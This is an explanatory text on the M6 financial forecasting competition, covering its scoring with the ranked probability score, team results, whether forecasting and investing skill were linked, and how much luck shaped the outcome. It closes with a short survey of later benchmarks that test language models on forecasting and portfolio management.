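M6 was the sixth in a series of forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis started. It covered 100 assets: 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose shares trade like stocks. The ETFs tracked whole markets or types of asset, such as Japanese shares, government bonds or gold. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets, from class 1 (worst) to class 5 (best).

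The team also gave each asset a portfolio weight, positive to buy, negative to sell short and zero to take no position. The absolute values of the weights had to add up to between 25 and 100 percent of the team's notional money. The rules did not require the team to base its weights on its probabilities.

The competition had twelve rounds, with entries for the first due on 6 March 2022 and for the last on 8 January 2023. Of the 226 teams that took part, the 163 that entered from the first round competed for the main prizes. There were prizes for forecasting, for investing and for the "duathlon", which averaged a team's ranks in the two. A team that sent nothing new kept its previous entry. Only 26 of the 163 sent a new entry in every round, and 39 never changed their first one.

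The rules split assets tied across a class boundary between the classes, one of the remedies for ties described earlier. If four assets tied for places 18 to 21 from the top, each counted as three quarters in class 5 and one quarter in class 4. One stock stopped trading in October 2022 after a takeover, and for the remaining rounds teams had to forecast where a return of exactly zero would rank.

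### The ranked probability score

The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score (RPS), an error score for probabilities over ordered classes. It compares cumulative probabilities. Let F_j be the forecast probability that the asset finishes in class j or lower, and let Q_j be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. With five classes,

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j - F_j)^2.$$

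A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower is better. A team's score is the average over all assets and rounds.

The benchmark was a uniform forecast, which gives every class a probability of 20 percent. Its cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset finishes in class 1, every Q_j is 1, so the gaps are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their squares sum to 1.2, and dividing by five gives 0.24. The table shows the same calculation for each outcome, both for the uniform forecast and for a forecast from the organisers' example entry, which gives class 5 a probability of 60 percent and each other class 10 percent.

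| Actual class | RPS, uniform forecast | RPS, 60% on class 5 | RPS, 100% on class 5 | Logarithmic score, 60% on class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.94 |

Accuracy would count the 60 percent forecast as equally wrong whether the asset finished in class 4 or class 1. Its RPS would be 0.10 for class 4 and 0.46 for class 1. In the class 4 case, it also beats the uniform forecast, because most of its probability was close to the class that occurred.

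A forecast that puts all its probability on one class receives a penalty of 0.2 for each class by which it misses. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, notes that picking the class at random gives an average penalty of 0.32, twice the benchmark's. To beat the benchmark, a team that always put all its probability on one class would have to miss by less than 0.8 classes on average, compared with 1.6 for random picks.

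### Why a proper score rewards honest probabilities

A score is strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected result only by stating the probabilities they really believe. For the RPS, this follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true probability of finishing in class j or lower is P_j. Then Q_j is 1 with probability P_j and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared gap is

$$P_j(1-F_j)^2 + (1-P_j)F_j^2 = P_j(1-P_j) + (F_j-P_j)^2.$$

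The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when F_j equals P_j.

Accuracy has no such penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that class 5 has a 21 percent chance and each of the other classes has 19.75 percent. Reporting 21 percent or 100 percent for class 5 gives the same expected accuracy, because both forecasts name class 5. The expected RPS is 0.161 if the forecaster reports these beliefs and 0.395 if the forecaster reports 100 percent.

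The logarithmic score is another strictly proper score. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred, so a uniform forecast over five classes always scores 1.61. It ignores the order of the classes, so the table shows 2.30 for both the near and the distant miss. It also penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the RPS does, since a forecast that gives zero probability to the class that occurs has an infinite score. The worst possible RPS is 0.80, so a few overconfident forecasts have only a limited effect on a team's average.

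That leniency mattered in M6 because the entrants were overconfident. Even among teams that beat the benchmark, classes given more than about a 30 percent chance occurred less often than forecast.

### How many teams beat the benchmarks

The investment benchmark was a portfolio split equally among all 100 assets. The organisers ranked portfolios by an information ratio, the sum of the daily returns divided by their standard deviation. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ratio is on a different scale from an ordinary Sharpe ratio. The best team's information ratio of 32.89 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.58, and the benchmark's 0.45 corresponds to 0.03.

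| Of the 163 teams | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the forecasting benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat the investment benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

If forecasting and investing results were unrelated, about 38 × 47/163, or 11 teams, would beat both benchmarks. That is the number that did.

The best team scored 0.1565, only 2.2 percent better than the uniform forecast's 0.16. The median team scored 0.162, and the average score was 0.179 because some teams did far worse than the benchmark. Averaging the forecasts of all the teams that submitted their own beat the benchmark. Under the RPS, an averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the teams do on average, but it does not always beat 0.16, so the combined forecasts contained some information.

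Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between RPS and information ratio was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 among the top fifth of teams by average rank, but choosing teams this way can create a correlation. A team with a mediocre forecasting rank can be in that group only if its investment rank is very good. Even if the two ranks were unrelated overall, they would have a correlation of about −0.5 within the top fifth. Because lower RPS and higher information ratios are better, this negative correlation between ranks would appear as a positive correlation between the raw scores.

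The 15 teams with the highest information ratios did not put more money into the assets they forecast well. Among these teams, the correlation between an asset's weight and its RPS was an insignificant 0.06.

### What the winners knew

The easiest way to beat the uniform forecast was to use the fact that ETFs are usually less volatile than single stocks. An ETF that holds hundreds of shares or bonds seldom has the best or worst return of the month, so it falls in the middle class more than 20 percent of the time. De Vilmarest and Werge (2023), in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting*, counted how often stocks and ETFs had fallen in each class from 2015 to 2020 and used these frequencies as a simple forecast. Vilar found that separate averages for stocks and ETFs generally beat the benchmark. Vilar's full method won the first quarter of the competition and finished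 eighth overall, with a score of 0.1573.

Filip Staněk won the duathlon, finishing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investing. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes a neural network that used 81 inputs, including past returns, past volatility and whether the asset was an ETF. Staněk added 900 similar assets to the competition's 100 to give the network more training data. The network scored 0.15689, and Staněk attributes all of its good performance to predicting volatility. When it gave an asset a higher chance of finishing in the best class, it usually also gave it a higher chance of finishing in the worst class, as happened with the momentum stocks in the previous section.

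A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of knowledge improves a forecaster's RPS. Suppose half the assets are of one type and half of another, and one forecaster knows only which assets are volatile while another knows only which are slightly more likely to do well.

| Forecaster | Probabilities for classes 1 to 5, first half | Probabilities for classes 1 to 5, second half | Expected RPS | Correlation between expected and actual class |
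|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.160 | none |
| Knows volatility | 30, 15, 10, 15, 30% | 10, 25, 30, 25, 10% | 0.155 | 0 |
| Knows direction | 17, 19, 20, 21, 23% | 23, 21, 20, 19, 17% | 0.159 | 0.10 |

Each row assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are correct. The volatility forecaster would have won the M6 forecasting prize by a clear margin. An investor could use its forecasts to limit risk, but not to choose which assets to buy. The direction forecaster would have finished well behind the leaders, yet Makridakis and colleagues class a correlation of 0.10 between forecast and return as "good" for an investor.

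Before the contest, Staněk tried several ways of turning the forecasts into portfolios, and none made money on past data. The portfolio that helped to win the duathlon therefore had little to do with the forecasts. It held 0.25 percent of the money in each asset, the smallest total the rules allowed, and only the number of short positions changed. All positions were long for the first four rounds. In rounds five to seven, as the ranking slipped, Staněk used the forecasts to choose ten assets to short, and they did no better than random choices. Staněk shorted everything in round eight, when the benchmark portfolio happened to lose 7.3 percent, and bought everything again in round nine, when the benchmark gained 11.0 percent. Staněk attributes the final rank mostly to chance.

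### The organisers' explanation

Makridakis and colleagues think that most teams treated forecasting and investing as separate tasks. They measured how closely each team's portfolio weights followed its forecasts and found that 59 of the 163 teams had portfolios connected or well connected to their forecasts, 42 had disconnected ones, and 16 tended to bet against their own forecasts. Separate prizes may have encouraged teams to treat the tasks separately, since a team could win money by concentrating on one.

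At a 2023 symposium, some forecasters argued that many entrants had skipped the forecasting and concentrated on their investments. The organisers replied that every investment decision involves a forecast, even if the investor never writes it down. They also found that teams took much more risk than their forecasts justified, which added a large random component to returns.

To test this, they rebuilt the portfolios. They converted each team's five probabilities into an expected class, shrank the resulting return forecasts towards zero, and combined them with their own estimates of the assets' risks. They then chose the weights with the highest expected return per unit of risk. The table groups the entries by how well the forecast ranking of returns matched the actual ranking in that round. The information ratios are medians.

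| Correlation between forecast and actual ranking | Information ratio, submitted portfolios | Information ratio, rebuilt portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The rebuilt portfolios follow the forecasts more closely, so good forecasts lead to larger gains and bad ones to larger losses. The organisers take this as evidence that forecasting and investing would have been clearly linked if teams had managed risk well. But the groups depend on each round's outcome, so nobody could have known in advance which group an entry would fall into. The table also sorts entries by whether they ordered the returns correctly, which is a different skill from achieving a good RPS.

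Sorting teams by RPS gives a weaker result. Rebuilding the ten best forecasters' portfolios from their forecasts raised their average information ratio from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median only from 0.37 to 0.50. Doing the same for the ten best investors lowered the average from 2.05 to 0.65 and the median from 1.15 to −0.12. The investors' forecasts therefore do not explain their success, and the organisers suggest that luck played a part.

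Better risk management would probably have strengthened the link somewhat, but it could not have created one for teams like Staněk's, whose forecasts contained almost no information about direction.

### How much twelve rounds can show

The best team had a Sharpe ratio of 2.58, but a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If 163 teams had no skill and held unrelated portfolios, the best ratio among them would average about 2.7. The real portfolios overlapped, which would lower that figure.

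Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' Sharpe ratios varied more than they would if all teams had the same expected ratio. In simulated contests where no team had any skill, the standard version of this test found differences every time, because one year is too short for comparing 163 teams. Staněk corrected it with a bootstrap that randomly reversed each team's portfolio in each round, turning purchases into short sales and vice versa. The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results are compatible with luck alone.

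The test does not rule out that some teams had skill, because a skilled team could easily have finished outside the top ranks. In Staněk's simulations, a team whose expected information ratio was almost twice that of the equal-weighted portfolio finished in the top ten only 14.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for a team that picked at random.

The prizes also rewarded teams for differing from the others, even when that was not good investing. Most teams mainly bought, so a team that sold short would finish far from the others, either near the top or near the bottom. Staněk designed a strategy that aimed only for first place, selling short when it was behind and copying the others when it was ahead. In the simulations its expected information ratio was negative (−6.78), but it won 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the skilled team and 0.6 percent for random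 picks. The published version, *M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025), reports that real teams with more short positions were more than eight times as likely to reach a top rank.

Schneider and colleagues looked for skill by measuring each team's alpha, the part of its return that market indices do not explain. With seven indices, 12 of the 163 alphas were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about eight expected by chance, and 11 of the 12 were negative. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the alphas were zero (p < 0.0001), but this is poor evidence of skill at beating the market because only one alpha was significantly positive. Such tests may also be unreliable with so many teams and so little data, as Staněk's simulations showed for Sharpe ratios.

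Teams' success in one round did not carry over to the next either. Schneider and colleagues simulated an investor who put money each month into the ten teams with the best returns in the month before. By the end of the contest, $100 had become $87.46. Investing in the ten worst teams instead turned $100 into $106.95. Eleven monthly choices are too few to justify investing in the worst teams, but the results give no support for investing in the best ones.

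The contest gives stronger evidence of skill in forecasting than in investing. Three teams beat the uniform forecast in all twelve rounds. If each round were a coin toss, a team would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this, and the expected number among 163 teams would be 0.04. The three teams very probably knew something, although it may have been little more than which assets were volatile. No team beat the investment benchmark in every round. One beat it in eleven, which coin tosses would produce about once in every two contests of this size.

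Makridakis and colleagues say that they cannot accept or reject market efficiency from one year of results. They would have preferred a contest lasting two to five years, but expected more teams to drop out of a longer one. The mix of 50 large US stocks and 50 ETFs is another limitation, because these assets differ in volatility far more than stocks alone would. This makes the uniform forecast easier to beat than it would be among similar companies.

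### Tests of AI systems since M6

Like M6, the Spanish test of four language models described earlier ran live and scored both forecasts and portfolios, though on a smaller scale. But it used accuracy against an index, so it did not reward a model for accurately estimating the uncertainty of its forecasts.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) also tests language models live. The models receive current market information and their own past decisions, then submit updated portfolio weights. They don't state any forecasts behind those weights, so the results can show which model earned more but not whether it forecast better.

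*PortBench* (2026) compares language models' financial knowledge with their skill at managing a portfolio. It uses prices from 2015 to 2025, so the models' training data may cover some of the test periods. The models scored highly on financial questions, but their portfolios had a better Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in only 65 of 120 evaluations. If the evaluations were independent, coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in five. The models held many assets but concentrated the money in ones that moved together, a failure of risk management like the one the M6 organisers described.

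*Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) scores both rankings and portfolios. A language model ranked macro factors (economy-wide influences on returns) using only estimates available at the time of each decision. The average monthly correlation between its forecast rankings and the actual rankings was 0.131, and the resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.71. A simple method that looked for similar conditions in the past had an average correlation of 0.070 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.29. The language model therefore had both the better average ranking score and the better portfolio, but its correlation was not significantly above zero (p = 0.11), and the simple method had a slightly higher median monthly correlation, 0.161 against 0.154.
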